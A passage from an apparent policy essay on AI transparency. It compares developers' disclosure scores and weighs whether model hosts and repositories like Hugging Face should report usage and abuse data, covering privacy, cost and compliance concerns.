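| Anthropic | Closed | 60% | 29% | 57% |
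| OpenAI | Closed | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Google | Closed | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| xAI | Closed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Publishing weights can't explain all of these differences. Google and xAI run their own models and could count every request, yet they received no points for usage data. IBM publishes weights and received nearly all of them, perhaps because its customers are mostly businesses and it knows many of them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half.

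Wan and colleagues now give a company credit on some questions if it explains that it lacks the information and names who has it. If this applies to usage data, an open-weight developer could earn points by stating that a repository or a commercial host has the figures. That would show the public where to ask for them.

As with Abraham and Bucknall's scores for disclosure, a low score doesn't mean that a company monitors its services badly. In 2025, 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Z.AI, which helped to write the most detailed framework for open weights, did not respond, so the index has no score for it.

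### Asking hosts and repositories instead

Developers of open-weight models may be poorly placed to track how their models are used. Partly for this reason, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in their June 2025 report for Governor Newsom that governments could collect data from the companies that distribute and run the models. Repositories could count downloads, commercial hosts could count requests or users, and both could publish regular reports on how people adopt different models.

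SB 53 did not adopt the idea, though its findings cite their report. The law puts its reporting duties on developers, including those that have given up the ability to see how their models are used.

The LAMEHUG malware queried Alibaba's Qwen model through Hugging Face. The model, with 32 billion parameters, was far too small for California's or New York's law to cover, and neither law would have required Hugging Face to report anything as a host. A reporting rule for hosts could have required Hugging Face, the company with the best evidence, to report it.

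#### Privacy

Supporters of open weights value them partly for privacy. Tse and colleagues, for example, mention organisations that must keep sensitive data on their own premises. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers would not be affected by a duty on hosts, because it doesn't use one. The duty could affect a company that rents a hosted model under a contract requiring the host to store no requests.

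The seriousness of this objection depends on what the host has to report. A total number of downloads or requests reveals very little about anyone. Bommasani and colleagues argue that most of the information they want raises no privacy problem, but concede that detailed usage data could. But totals contain little evidence of misuse. If a host reported two billion requests to GLM-5.3, readers would not know whether ten or ten million of them were for fraud. To estimate that, the host would have to examine at least a sample of requests.

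A compromise would require every large host to report totals, and those that already check for abuse to report how many accounts they have closed. A host could report that it had banned 300 accounts for fraud without identifying anyone or storing more data than it does now. Like developers' own figures, these counts would partly reflect how hard each host had looked for abuse. But if each host also reported its total number of accounts, researchers could start to calculate closure rates.

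#### Cost

Bommasani and colleagues expect the burden of reporting to be modest because companies already produce much of the information for their own purposes. This is convincing for large hosts, which count requests to charge for them, and for Hugging Face, which already publishes download figures. It is less convincing for a volunteer who runs a small repository or offers a free model to a few hundred people. A hundred hours of paperwork a year would hardly matter to Amazon but might lead the volunteer to stop. Tse and colleagues likewise want to concentrate on the most capable models to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem.

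A size threshold, like the one in Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3, would solve most of this problem, though someone who wants to avoid scrutiny could choose a small host. This may be hard with the largest models, because few small hosts can afford the hardware to run them. But almost any host could run a model that can write fake bank messages.

Governments would also have to pay people to read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US government's programme for mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably exceed the cost. They recommend starting with a narrow list of harms so that important reports aren't overlooked among trivial ones.

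#### Would hosts report what they find?

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that people will. Bommasani and colleagues mention low compliance with laws that require people to report adverse reactions to vaccines. A host might fear that reporting fraud would drive away customers or invite lawsuits. In aviation, NASA collects safety reports confidentially on behalf of the regulator to encourage people to report, and a similar arrangement might work for hosts.

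Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that developers could earn an exemption from some mandatory reporting if they tested a model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This would serve the public fairly well for open-weight models, because it would give up reports that the developer could seldom make anyway and get something like OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss in return. It would work less well for models behind an API, where the developer's reports can contain facts that no test would reveal.

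None of these proposals would have identified the fraudster who wrote the fake bank messages on a private computer. Strict rules for hosts would also give other fraudsters a reason to avoid hosts, so the rules would probably work best for models too large to run at home.
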